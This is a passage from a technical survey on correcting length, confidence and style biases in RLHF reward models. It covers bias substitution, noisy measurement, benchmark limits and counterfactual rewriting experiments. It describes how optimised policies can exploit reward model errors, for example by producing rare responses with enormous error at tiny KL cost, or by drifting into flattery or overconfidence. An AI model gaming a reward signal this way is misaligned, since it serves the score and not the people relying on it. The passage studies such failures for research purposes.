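A regression on both features finds the right coefficients, 1 and 1. Lamparth and colleagues prove that subtracting a feature multiplied by its coefficient from such a joint regression reduces the score's linear reliance on that feature to zero and leaves its reliance on the others unchanged. Here, subtracting the length term leaves $q + C$, which doesn't depend on length once confidence is fixed. This score correlates negatively with length because longer responses are less confident. A developer who checked only the correlation with length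 would therefore reject this correction and accept the one that still rewards length. The joint regression also requires the developer to think of including confidence.

The same example shows how correcting for one feature can push a policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues show that if the features of the starting policy's responses follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the score is linear with coefficients $c$, then KL-regularised training moves the average features by $\Sigma c/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the averages move by the following numbers of standard deviations:

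| Score | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, $q + L + C$ | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Length-only slope subtracted, $q + 0.4L + C$ | 0 | +0.84 |
| Joint coefficient subtracted, $q + C$ | −0.40 | +1.00 |

Every version of the score gives the same bonus for confidence, but confidence rises more after either correction because the original length bonus favoured long, hedged responses, which held confidence down. This is bias substitution, in the same direction as in Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment, where a length penalty made the policy overconfident. In this example it doesn't lower quality, which is unrelated to both features and rises equally in all three cases. If confident responses in the starting policy tended to be worse, the extra confidence would lower quality.

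Subtraction can also change how strongly the policy responds to the score. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the removed feature had partly cancelled the others, so removing it raises the average squared score from 1.25 to 2. Larger scores have the same effect as a smaller KL penalty, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also define a correction that rescales the scores to their original size, which separates the effect of removing a feature from that of stronger optimisation.

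### Length that is partly quality

In the examples so far, a good enough regression would find the right correction. That stops being true when length contributes to quality. Let $e$ be the part of quality that has nothing to do with length, with variance 1, and suppose

$$\text{quality} = 0.5L + e, \qquad r = L + e$$

Longer responses are better here, but the reward model gives length twice the weight it should. The slope of the score on length is 1, so a full linear correction subtracts all of $L$ and leaves $e$. This lowers the correlation between score and quality from about 0.95 to 0.89. If $L$ and $e$ are both normal, the uncorrected score ranks 90 per cent of random pairs in the right order, and the corrected score ranks only 85 per cent correctly. A correction using half the slope would have recovered quality exactly.

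In this example, removing any amount up to six sevenths of the slope improves on the original score, even if it isn't the best amount. Removing more makes the score worse, and the usual target of zero correlation requires removing more. Fitting a curve instead of a line doesn't help, because the relation is already linear.

A partial correction works perfectly here only because length affects quality in the same way on every prompt. Suppose instead that half the prompts ask for essays, where quality is $L + e$, and half ask for single facts, where quality is $e$. The table gives the correlation of each score with quality.

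| Amount of slope removed | Essay prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All | 0.71 | 1.00 |

No single length correction is right for both kinds of prompt. A developer could use a different slope for each kind, but would still need to know how much length adds to quality in each, and the scores don't contain that information.

Removing a feature from the reward can lower quality even when the feature contributes nothing to quality. In another simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, a spurious feature had a correlation of 0.5 with quality among the starting policy's responses. The bonus for the feature had happened to steer the policy towards better responses, and removing the bonus lowered true quality after optimisation by about 0.16. When the correlation was −0.5, the same correction raised quality by the same amount.

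### Noisy measurement

Developers can count words exactly, but they usually have to measure confidence or agreement with the user through a classifier or another language model, which introduces errors. The reliability of such a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the feature itself rather than from error.

Take a spurious feature $F$ with variance 1 and a score of $q + F$. The developer can only observe $M = F + n$, where $n$ is random error, and the reliability is 0.7. The slope of the score on $M$ is then 0.7, and subtracting $0.7M$ leaves

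$$r' = q + 0.3F - 0.7n$$

The corrected score has zero correlation with the measurement but keeps 30 per cent of the feature's effect. It also gains measurement error with a variance of 0.21. Subtracting all of $M$ would remove the feature's effect completely but raise the error variance to 0.43. Averaging two measurements with independent errors improves the reliability to 0.82, which still leaves 18 per cent of the effect.

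An error in measuring one feature also biases the correction for others. In the earlier example with length and confidence, the joint regression gave the correct coefficient of 1 for length. If the developer measures confidence with a reliability of 0.7, the same regression gives 0.86, and the corrected score still rises by 0.14 points per standard deviation of length at fixed confidence.

Developers who correct for length usually want to remove the effect of padding, but word count is an imperfect measure of padding because it also includes useful words. Subtracting a term based on word count therefore removes some of the reward for quality instead of just adding noise.

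### Why preference data can't settle what length is worth

More comparisons would help with some of these problems, such as an imprecise slope, but not with deciding how much of the preference for length is legitimate. Suppose raters choose between responses as if each were worth $L + e$. The raters could be right, in which case there is nothing to correct. Quality could instead be $0.5L + e$, with the raters adding another $0.5L$ out of bias, or it could be $e$ alone, with their whole preference for length being a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, all three explanations give the same probability for every possible choice:

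$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big((L_1 + e_1) - (L_2 + e_2)\big)$$

Collecting more comparisons would not show which of the three cases holds, because all three would fit the data equally well. Yet the right correction is to subtract none of the length effect in one case, half in another and all of it in the third. If true quality means rater preference, the developer only has to remove any length effect the reward model has beyond the raters' own preference for length. If it means expert judgement or correctness, the developer needs information from outside the comparisons.

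Causal diagrams help show what that information would have to be. Content may be a confounder, a common cause of length and quality. A fuller answer is then longer and better because of what it contains, and the length itself adds nothing to its quality, so two responses with the same content should get the same score. Alternatively, length may be a mediator, meaning that content affects quality partly through length. For example, a proof that has room to show every step may be easier to follow than a compressed version, in which case the extra length should get some credit.

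Subtracting the full slope of the score on word count is wrong whether length is a mediator or content is a confounder. In the first case, the correction removes legitimate credit for length. In the second, it removes part of the credit for content, because responses with more content are also longer and the regression has no separate measure of content. Lamparth and colleagues think length contributes directly, by making a response more comprehensive, and also has indirect effects through features such as hedging and agreement with the user. They argue that preference data can identify this causal structure only partially at best.

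Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, draw a diagram in which the prompt leads to both content and length, which may affect each other and together produce the response. They point out that ordinary pairs of responses can't isolate the effect of length, because a longer response nearly always differs in content as well. They therefore create counterfactual pairs by rewriting a response at a different length with the same meaning, or at about the same length with different content.

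Their approach makes three assumptions:

- A response divides, at least approximately, into content and length, which affect the score only through the response itself.
- An editor can change one of them without changing the other.
- When two responses are about equally long, any preference between them reflects the quality of their content.

The last assumption fails if two equally long responses differ in confidence or formatting. The second assumption is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as the same content. Kim and colleagues treat two responses as having the same content if they convey the same meaning, even when they differ in tone, redundancy or structure. But someone who thinks repetition helps beginners would say that removing it makes the response worse. So defining content involves deciding which uses of length are legitimate.

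Kim and colleagues also use the reward model's rankings to decide which training examples to relabel. If the model prefers response A to response B, but usually reverses that ranking when they change one response's length, they classify the original preference as length bias. They then train the model to prefer B to a version of A shortened or lengthened to match B. This is reasonable if the edit preserves everything of value in A. If shortening A removed a useful explanation, both rankings may have been correct, and the new label trains the model to rank the full version of A below B as well.

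### When theory can recover the right features

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that spurious features can be separated from the rest under stronger assumptions. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response, that the text contains enough information to recover these variables, and that the developer has a surrogate for the spurious feature, such as response length. They count the hidden variables that depend on the surrogate as spurious and the rest as bias-free.

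The paper's first theorem gives a condition under which a developer can recover all the information in the bias-free variables and nothing else. Changes in the surrogate must affect the spurious variables strongly enough that any event that depends on those variables has different probabilities for at least two values of the surrogate. The hidden variables can otherwise influence one another in complicated ways. A reward model trained on the recovered information would be independent of the surrogate, which is stronger than having zero correlation with it and would remove the curved bonus from the first example.

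However, the theorem gets this result by defining "bias-free" as independent of the surrogate. In the example where quality is $0.5L + e$, using length as the surrogate recovers $e$ and discards the $0.5L$ term. A reward model trained on $e$ has a 0.89 correlation with quality, the same as the score after full linear subtraction. The guarantee is therefore useful for a feature that has no connection with quality, but it doesn't establish whether length is such a feature.

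Ng and colleagues also consider the case where the developer has no surrogate but has data from several human raters who care about different things. Suppose all the raters care about accuracy and clarity, but one also likes length, another likes bullet points and a third likes a confident tone. The second theorem shows that the developer can recover the variables all the raters share, in this case accuracy and clarity, if each rater's reward is a linear function of the variables that matter to that rater, and if both the responses and the raters' weights vary enough.

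The shared variables are the right ones only if every rater cares about every legitimate aspect of quality and no spurious feature appeals to all raters. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature which every rater uses would be indistinguishable from a real one. Length is a worrying case because a mild preference for longer answers may be very common. Conversely, a single rater who never checks facts would remove accuracy from the shared set. The developer would also have to know which rater supplied each judgement. The theorem models each rater's reward as a noisy number, which is more informative than a choice between two responses. Ng and colleagues develop and test their practical method only for the case with a surrogate.

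### Rare errors under strong optimisation

Errors in a corrected score can do a lot of damage even if they are small on average, if they are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error, and examines whether a KL penalty is enough to protect quality when a policy optimises $U$. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

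Suppose errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses, and errors above a million occur once in a trillion. A policy could produce errors above 1,000 in one response per thousand and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average score by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.006. Producing errors above a million in one response per million would give the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. Moving further into the tail can make the divergence arbitrarily small. If the tail were exponential, with errors above $x$ having probability $e^{-x}$, the one-in-a-thousand strategy would have a KL divergence of about 1.

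Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and producing responses that are no better on average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem can also occur without a KL penalty, when a system keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the kept responses falls back to what it would be without selection.

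Partially removing a heavy-tailed error doesn't solve this, because 30 per cent of a heavy-tailed quantity is still heavy-tailed. A correction that leaves 30 per cent of a feature's effect, as in the example with noisy measurement, would only postpone the failure to higher scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent the failure. They also say that training might not find the damaging policies, because these are only one family among many that score highly.

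Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open-source reward models they tested, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, although its scores for random sequences of tokens were harder to interpret. They also used an automated search to look for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1 per cent of its responses would have gained less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search may have missed extreme scores, and other models may still have heavy tails.

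Light tails alone are also not enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound, quality and error are both light-tailed, and the error is independent of quality. They say that real reward models seem to violate the independence condition, and a linear correction can violate it too. When quality is $0.5L + e$ and full subtraction leaves a score of $e$, the error is $-0.5L$, which has a correlation of −0.45 with quality. The corrected score then tends to be too low for better responses, and the theorem no longer guarantees that optimising it will improve quality.

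## What scores on fixed comparisons can show

The quickest way to test a correction is to run the reward model on a stored set of responses before and after applying the correction. Someone has already labelled the better response to each prompt, so the test takes minutes and produces a single accuracy figure. Corrections appear to work well by this measure.

### Accuracy before and after correction

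Huang and colleagues tested their calibration on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. One variant, which subtracts a fixed length penalty and then applies the local regression, raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. Scores fell for four of the models, none by more than about a point. Using the regression to correct for headings, lists and bold text instead of length raised scores by nearly 2 points.

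Higher accuracy doesn't show that the length bias has gone. The fixed penalty alone also raised RewardBench scores, but Huang and colleagues found that it made reward models prefer shorter responses. It reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length only from 0.29 to 0.21, while the regression reduced it to 0.02. If a benchmark's correct responses tend to be the shorter ones, a new bias towards short responses will raise accuracy, as a real improvement would. A developer can check whether a benchmark rewards this bias by measuring the accuracy of a rule that always picks the shorter response.

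The variant with the best RewardBench result, which adds a fixed penalty to the regression, did worse on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to judge stored AlpacaEval responses, including some from language models told to be either detailed or concise. They measured how much asking for detail or concision changed each language model's win rate. The variation was 9 to 12 per cent with the regression alone. Adding the penalty raised it to between 15 and 26 per cent for seven reward models and left it unchanged for the eighth. Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too strong because AlpacaEval responses differ more in length.

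RewardBench is now out of date. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them from real conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. In most of its six subject areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Correctness is usually something that can be checked, but the method of checking varies. Programs check whether a response follows precise instructions, while two language models have to agree on whether it is factually accurate, so a reward model that makes the same factual errors as those two models will have its errors marked as correct.

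On this harder test, accuracy fell by 0.8 points after the length correction, which Fein and colleagues count as no significant loss. Their statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more. They chose that margin because it is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so a correction could pass the statistical test and still drop a model from first place to fifth. The measured loss is much smaller, but it is an average over five reward models, so some may have lost more.

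Accuracy also didn't reflect other changes in the scores. Fein and colleagues found that their corrections generally narrowed the gap between the average scores of chosen and rejected responses. They see this as a sign that the corrections removed spurious influences. But a policy trained on scores with narrower gaps and the same KL penalty would stay closer to its starting point, even if every ranking were unchanged.

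Fein and colleagues' results show that a reward model's apparent length bias can depend on which responses the test contains. For the model then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, score and length had a correlation of 0.27 on that benchmark before correction, yet the same model penalises wordy solutions to maths problems. A developer who looked only at RewardBench 2 would conclude that the model favours length and subtract points from long responses, which would worsen the penalty on wordy solutions. Their correction, built from the maths solutions, slightly raised the correlation on RewardBench 2, to 0.31.

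### Separating style from correctness

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests directly whether style outweighs substance in a reward model's scores. Each prompt has a correct response and a subtly wrong one, and both come in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In an easy pair, the correct response has the richer style. In a normal pair the styles match, and in a hard pair the wrong response has the richer style. A reward model that scored responses only on correctness would do equally well on all three kinds of pair.

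The best reward model in the original tests picked the correct response in 89.0 per cent of easy pairs but only 46.6 per cent of hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. These results are from 2024, before the newer models that penalise verbosity, so they don't measure today's reward models.

A corrected model should be judged on easy and normal pairs as well as hard ones. A model that ignored content and always picked the plainer response would get every hard pair right and every easy pair wrong. So if a correction raises accuracy on hard pairs but lowers it on easy ones, it may only have replaced a preference for rich style with a preference for plain style. A correction should narrow the gap between accuracy on easy and hard pairs without lowering accuracy on normal pairs, where style can't help.

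*RM-Bench* also tests best-of-N selection on coding and maths problems. Reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better answers from a 13-billion-parameter language model. This result is good evidence for tasks with checkable answers, but the test doesn't cover open-ended writing, where style is harder to separate from quality.

### Surface cues in the labels

A benchmark can contain the same confounds as the data used to train a reward model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automatic search for these confounds. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The procedure then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict the label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. On RewardBench 2, it found several readable patterns that predict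 which responses the benchmark labels as better.

Not every such pattern is spurious. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one response that declines a request and three that comply. A phrase such as "I can't help with that" would predict the label, but it isn't spurious, because declining is what makes the response correct. Ravuru and Srivastava's formal definition covers any attribute that changes the probability of a label, although they ask the language model for patterns that the task doesn't logically require and filter out those that look definitional.

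Other cues could come from the way Malik and colleagues produced the wrong responses. In one part of the benchmark, a language model wrote them in answer to slightly altered prompts. In another, some came from a model instructed to make subtle factual errors. If these instructions also changed the length or tone of the responses, a reward model could use the difference without detecting the errors. A pattern is spurious if you could remove it without changing which response is better.

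Finding a cue in the labels also doesn't prove that any reward model uses it. *UNMASK* includes a later stage that rewrites texts to remove a pattern and measures whether a model's prediction changes, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not run this stage on RewardBench 2. They ran it on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa, a similar language model, on six. On a task about positive and negative reviews, they found no pattern that the models relied on.

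If a reward model uses a spurious cue that the benchmark also contains, correcting for that cue will lower the model's accuracy. The loss will look like overcorrection, even though the model has improved. A small drop like the one Fein and colleagues measured could therefore mean either that the correction removed some real quality or that the model stopped relying on a spurious cue, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

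### Predicting results after optimisation

Developers care about benchmark accuracy mainly because they expect a more accurate reward model to select better responses or train a model to produce them. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten reward models, each trained with a different number of labels deliberately flipped. Each model in turn served as the "golden" standard of quality, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 combinations.

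For each combination, they optimised one policy with the substitute and another with the standard itself. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the substitute had achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{sub}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the golden model's average score for a policy's responses, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A value of 1 means the substitute worked as well as the standard.

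The substitute's accuracy on RewardBench predicted this value moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. Substitutes with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. For maths prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results was only about 0.15. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions only slightly.

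Accuracy would be a much better guide if a reward model's errors were random noise. Wen and colleagues consider a score that is the sum of true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. In that case, a fixed share $d$ of any gain in score is real, and it depends only on the accuracy $A$:

$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

At 75 per cent accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90 per cent, about nine tenths of it is. The experiments did not always follow this pattern. Stronger best-of-N selection with the substitutes hardly ever lowered the golden score when the golden model was the one trained without flipped labels, but when the golden model was trained with 15 per cent of its labels flipped, the score eventually fell for nearly every substitute. Length bias also isn't independent noise, nor is the error left by a correction that removes real quality.

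The experiment has no independent measure of quality, because it always uses another reward model as the standard. All ten models started from the same language model and were trained on versions of the same data, so they may share a preference for long responses, which the experiment would then count as quality. The models also differ in the share of random label errors in their training data, whereas a corrected and an uncorrected reward model differ systematically in how they treat one feature. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 may therefore be too optimistic for judging corrections.

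Malik and colleagues compared reward models' RewardBench 2 scores with their results on outside tasks, most of which had checkable answers. The 113 models each chose from 16 responses to problems in maths, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87, which is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones for best-of-N.

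The correlation of 0.87 is weaker evidence about small differences. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. With the same linear relation and the same scatter, models whose scores were only a fifth as spread out would show a correlation of about 0.33. A correction typically changes a reward model's score by a point or two, so the high correlation is little evidence of whether such a change will lead to better responses.

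Reinforcement learning weakened the relation between benchmark score and policy quality much further. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and measured each policy's average score on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a comparison model trained directly on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the comparison model.

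Some high-scoring reward models did much worse. This happened when the reward model and the policy started from different versions of a language model, such as two that different developers had trained further from the same Llama base model. It also happened when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

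Two other findings are less favourable to benchmark scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. The paper introduces a rival benchmark, but Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers had begun to tune their models to RewardBench. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score in a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues trained the weakest policy. Malik and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that reward models with different accuracy train similarly good policies. Both descriptions can be true if the policies differed only slightly, so the study is better evidence of a weak relation between scores and policy quality than of a reversed one.

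### Low error without good results

Part of the difficulty is that a benchmark measures errors on the responses it contains, while optimisation pushes a policy towards the responses with the highest scores. In a 2025 paper that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Fluri and colleagues showed that limiting a reward model's average error doesn't in general guarantee low regret, meaning a small gap between the true reward a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved.

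Suppose a policy produces one kind of bad response once in 10,000 times. The reward model scores it 2 points higher than every other response, when it should score no higher, and makes no other errors. The reward model's average error is then only 0.0002 points, and a test set of 3,000 responses from this policy would have a 74 per cent chance of containing none of these bad responses.

With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The optimised policy would produce it more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If the excess were 0.5 points instead of 2, the bad response would appear only about 1.5 per cent of the time. So whether an error is harmless depends on both its rarity and its size relative to the KL coefficient. A correction estimated from ordinary responses may leave an error like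 this unchanged.

### Outcomes that no benchmark can separate

Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result about corrections. They compare the policy trained with the original reward model to the one trained with the corrected model. They then classify the correction by whether true reward rises or falls and whether any spurious feature other than the corrected one changes on average.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
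|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They add a category for corrections whose outcome depends on the responses used to estimate them. For example, with the curved length bonus described earlier, estimating the slope from short responses instead of average ones turned a loss of quality into a gain.

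Under their first theorem, no score computed from fixed test data can always distinguish success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the data include the exact true reward of every response. The theorem covers accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them. Lamparth and colleagues place RewardBench, RewardBench 2's overall accuracy and RM-Bench among the scores it covers.

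The proof uses four starting policies. A simplified version can reuse the earlier score for quality, length and confidence, $r = q + L + C$, with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature and a KL coefficient of 1. The correction subtracts $L$ from the score. If the features of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed, the correction lowers the trained policy's average for each feature by that feature's covariance with length in those responses. Confidence therefore rises if the starting policy's longer responses tend to be less confident, and quality rises if they tend to be worse.

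| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the benchmark are identical in all four rows. Each benchmark response therefore has the same original score, corrected score and true quality in every row, and any figure computed from them is also the same. Only the policy being trained differs, and the benchmark doesn't contain it.

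This existence proof shows that the same benchmark result can occur with any of the four outcomes, but not how often each one happens in practice. It is compatible with the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found, because a benchmark can be accurate for most reward models without guaranteeing anything about a particular correction. A benchmark can still expose a bad correction. If accuracy falls to the level of guessing, something has gone wrong, whatever the starting policy.

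The theorem also assumes that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they did, and had true-quality labels, a developer could in principle predict the outcome without training by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and recalculating the averages. But a few high-scoring responses soon dominate those averages. In the example above, if quality and confidence are uncorrelated, 1,000 weighted responses give about as much information as 135 unweighted ones. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, they give less information than a single unweighted response.

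When Wen and colleagues built test sets from responses by the language model they were going to optimise, accuracy did not consistently predict the results of optimisation any better. Accuracy counts every pair equally, while optimisation depends heavily on the highest scores. The most informative pairs for PPO compared one of the best responses with a middling one, whereas those for best-of-N compared a middling response with a poor one.

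The companion theorem shows that a developer can always identify the outcome if they also have responses from the policies optimised with the original and corrected rewards, and know those responses' true reward and spurious features. The proof is short because the categories are defined by exactly those measurements. Developers still need to find a measure of true reward whose errors the reward model doesn't share.

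Applying the categories takes some judgement too. Read literally, they require the other spurious features not to change at all. No experiment could confirm that, so Lamparth and colleagues also give a version that ignores changes within a margin of error. A change in either direction counts, so a length correction that also made a policy less overconfident would be a contaminated success. Because the categories are based only on averages, they would not detect a policy that started writing more very short and very long responses while its average length stayed the same.

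The test's result also depends on which spurious features the developer lists. Suppose a length correction makes a policy flatter its users more and give worse answers, but the developer hasn't listed flattery. True reward would fall while the listed features stayed the same, so the test would classify the result as overcorrection. The developer would then probably weaken the length correction, when the reward model's preference for flattery also needed correcting.

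## Experiments that change one feature of a response

Responses in a benchmark usually differ in many ways, so their scores alone don't show which difference a reward model responds to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set in which the most negative responses also contain more typos. A developer who compared average scores would conclude that the reward model penalises negativity, even if it penalises only typos.

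A counterfactual pair is meant to avoid this. The experimenter takes a response, writes a second version that differs, as nearly as possible, in one feature, and has the reward model score both. The average difference over many pairs is the effect of the feature on the score:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y^{(1)}) - r(x, y^{(0)})\big]$$

Here $y^{(1)}$ is a response with the feature and $y^{(0)}$ is the same response without it. The feature's effect on the score can depend on the original response, since padding a concise response may change its score by a different amount than trimming a wordy one. A good reward model should respond to many features, so the experimenter needs a standard of quality, such as known answers or human votes, to call an effect a bias.

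### Wordy answers to maths problems

Fein and colleagues tested how often reward models score correct maths solutions above incorrect ones when the correct solutions are concise and when they are wordy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the solutions, for problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wordy correct ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. The concise and wordy solutions are the same ones that define the length direction. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is concise or wordy.

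Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and four recent ones, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution higher, before and after they projected the length direction out of its activations.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Wordy, before | Wordy, after |
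|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer solutions, which accounts for its 83.7 per cent accuracy on pairs with wordy solutions. When the two solutions are about equally long, it does no better than guessing. Projection removes this bias as intended, so accuracy on the wordy pairs drops by 37 points.

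The four recent models, whose developers curated the training data to discourage verbosity, overcorrect. The Allen Institute model scored the wrong solution higher in 19 per cent of pairs when the correct one was concise and in 44 per cent when it was wordy. Projection closed most of the gap for three of the four models. For the Skywork Llama model, the gap shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

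The reward models compared a wordy correct solution with a wrong one. A maths teacher might prefer a concise solution to a wordy one, but would still not mark the wrong one higher. The wordy solutions may be worse than the concise ones, because the rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and additional context, which a school problem may not need, and an 8-billion-parameter model can introduce slips when it expands a solution.

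The penalty doesn't seem to extend to every kind of text. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the three Skywork models, reports results on RM-Bench. The Llama model picked the correct response in 97.0 per cent of easy pairs, where that response has the richer style, and 86.5 per cent of hard pairs, where the wrong one does. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.9 and 70.1 per cent. Both did much better on hard pairs than an earlier Skywork model, which scored 49.3 per cent, but they still seem to favour rich style on this benchmark. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that bias had fallen but not disappeared. The average rate across several kinds of bias was 11.4 for two Skywork-Reward-V2 models and 20.6 for an older one.

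### When the rewriter changes more than it should

Language models used to write counterfactual pairs rarely change only what they are asked to change. To demonstrate this, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The true effect of the first letter on a reward model's score should be close to zero. When they asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began, it also corrected the typos.

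One review that began with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. A rewritten version that began with a consonant and had no typos scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, even though the rewrite also removed the typos.

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues propose, rewrites the response a second time to restore the original feature. For a response that starts out with the feature, it calculates

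$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite that removes the feature and $\text{Re}(\cdot,1)$ one that adds it. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again, still had no typos and scored −5.6. Both versions in the comparison had now passed through GPT-4o, so the typo correction cancelled out and the estimated effect was zero. Over the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

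The method provably gives the right average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that those changes add to the score separately from the feature being tested. Correcting typos probably satisfies the first assumption, because GPT-4o does it in both directions.

Length is harder to isolate because a language model asked to lengthen a response will often add facts or examples, and one asked to shorten a response will often remove them. Suppose the added material is useful and worth 0.5 points, while the extra words are worth nothing. If the second rewrite removes that material, the two versions differ in content as well as length, and RATE gives a length effect of 0.5. The change in content doesn't cancel out because it depends on whether the rewrite lengthens or shortens the response.

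Reber and colleagues used RATE's double rewriting to test several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in 2024. They found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses gave, and suggest that much of the reported length bias could be an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to fix several biases in an earlier reward model, including length bias. RATE's estimates suggest that it reduced length bias by less than the simple comparison implied, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

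### Length as information

Whether length counts as a spurious feature is partly a matter of definition, since a longer response usually contains more information. Hu and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), explain a judge's preference by two properties of the response. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it tends to grow with length. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. In their account, length affects a judge's preference mainly through information mass.

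They tested the division by having language models write responses in different styles and having models such as GPT-4 judge them. They used one prompt to request a verbose response full of trivial information and tangents, and another to request a response that addresses the core of the question in depth. Both prompts tend to produce long responses, but only the second is meant to produce material that helps the reader.

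The judges were general language models instead of reward models, so the results may not carry over exactly. The division still helps interpret the other experiments. Fein and colleagues' wordy solutions explain each step in more detail, so they have more information mass as well as more words. A reward model that scores them lower could be penalising repetition or detail, which would need different corrections. An experiment could separate the two by adding 300 words of repetition to one copy of a solution and 300 words of worked steps to another.

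### Hedging and stated confidence

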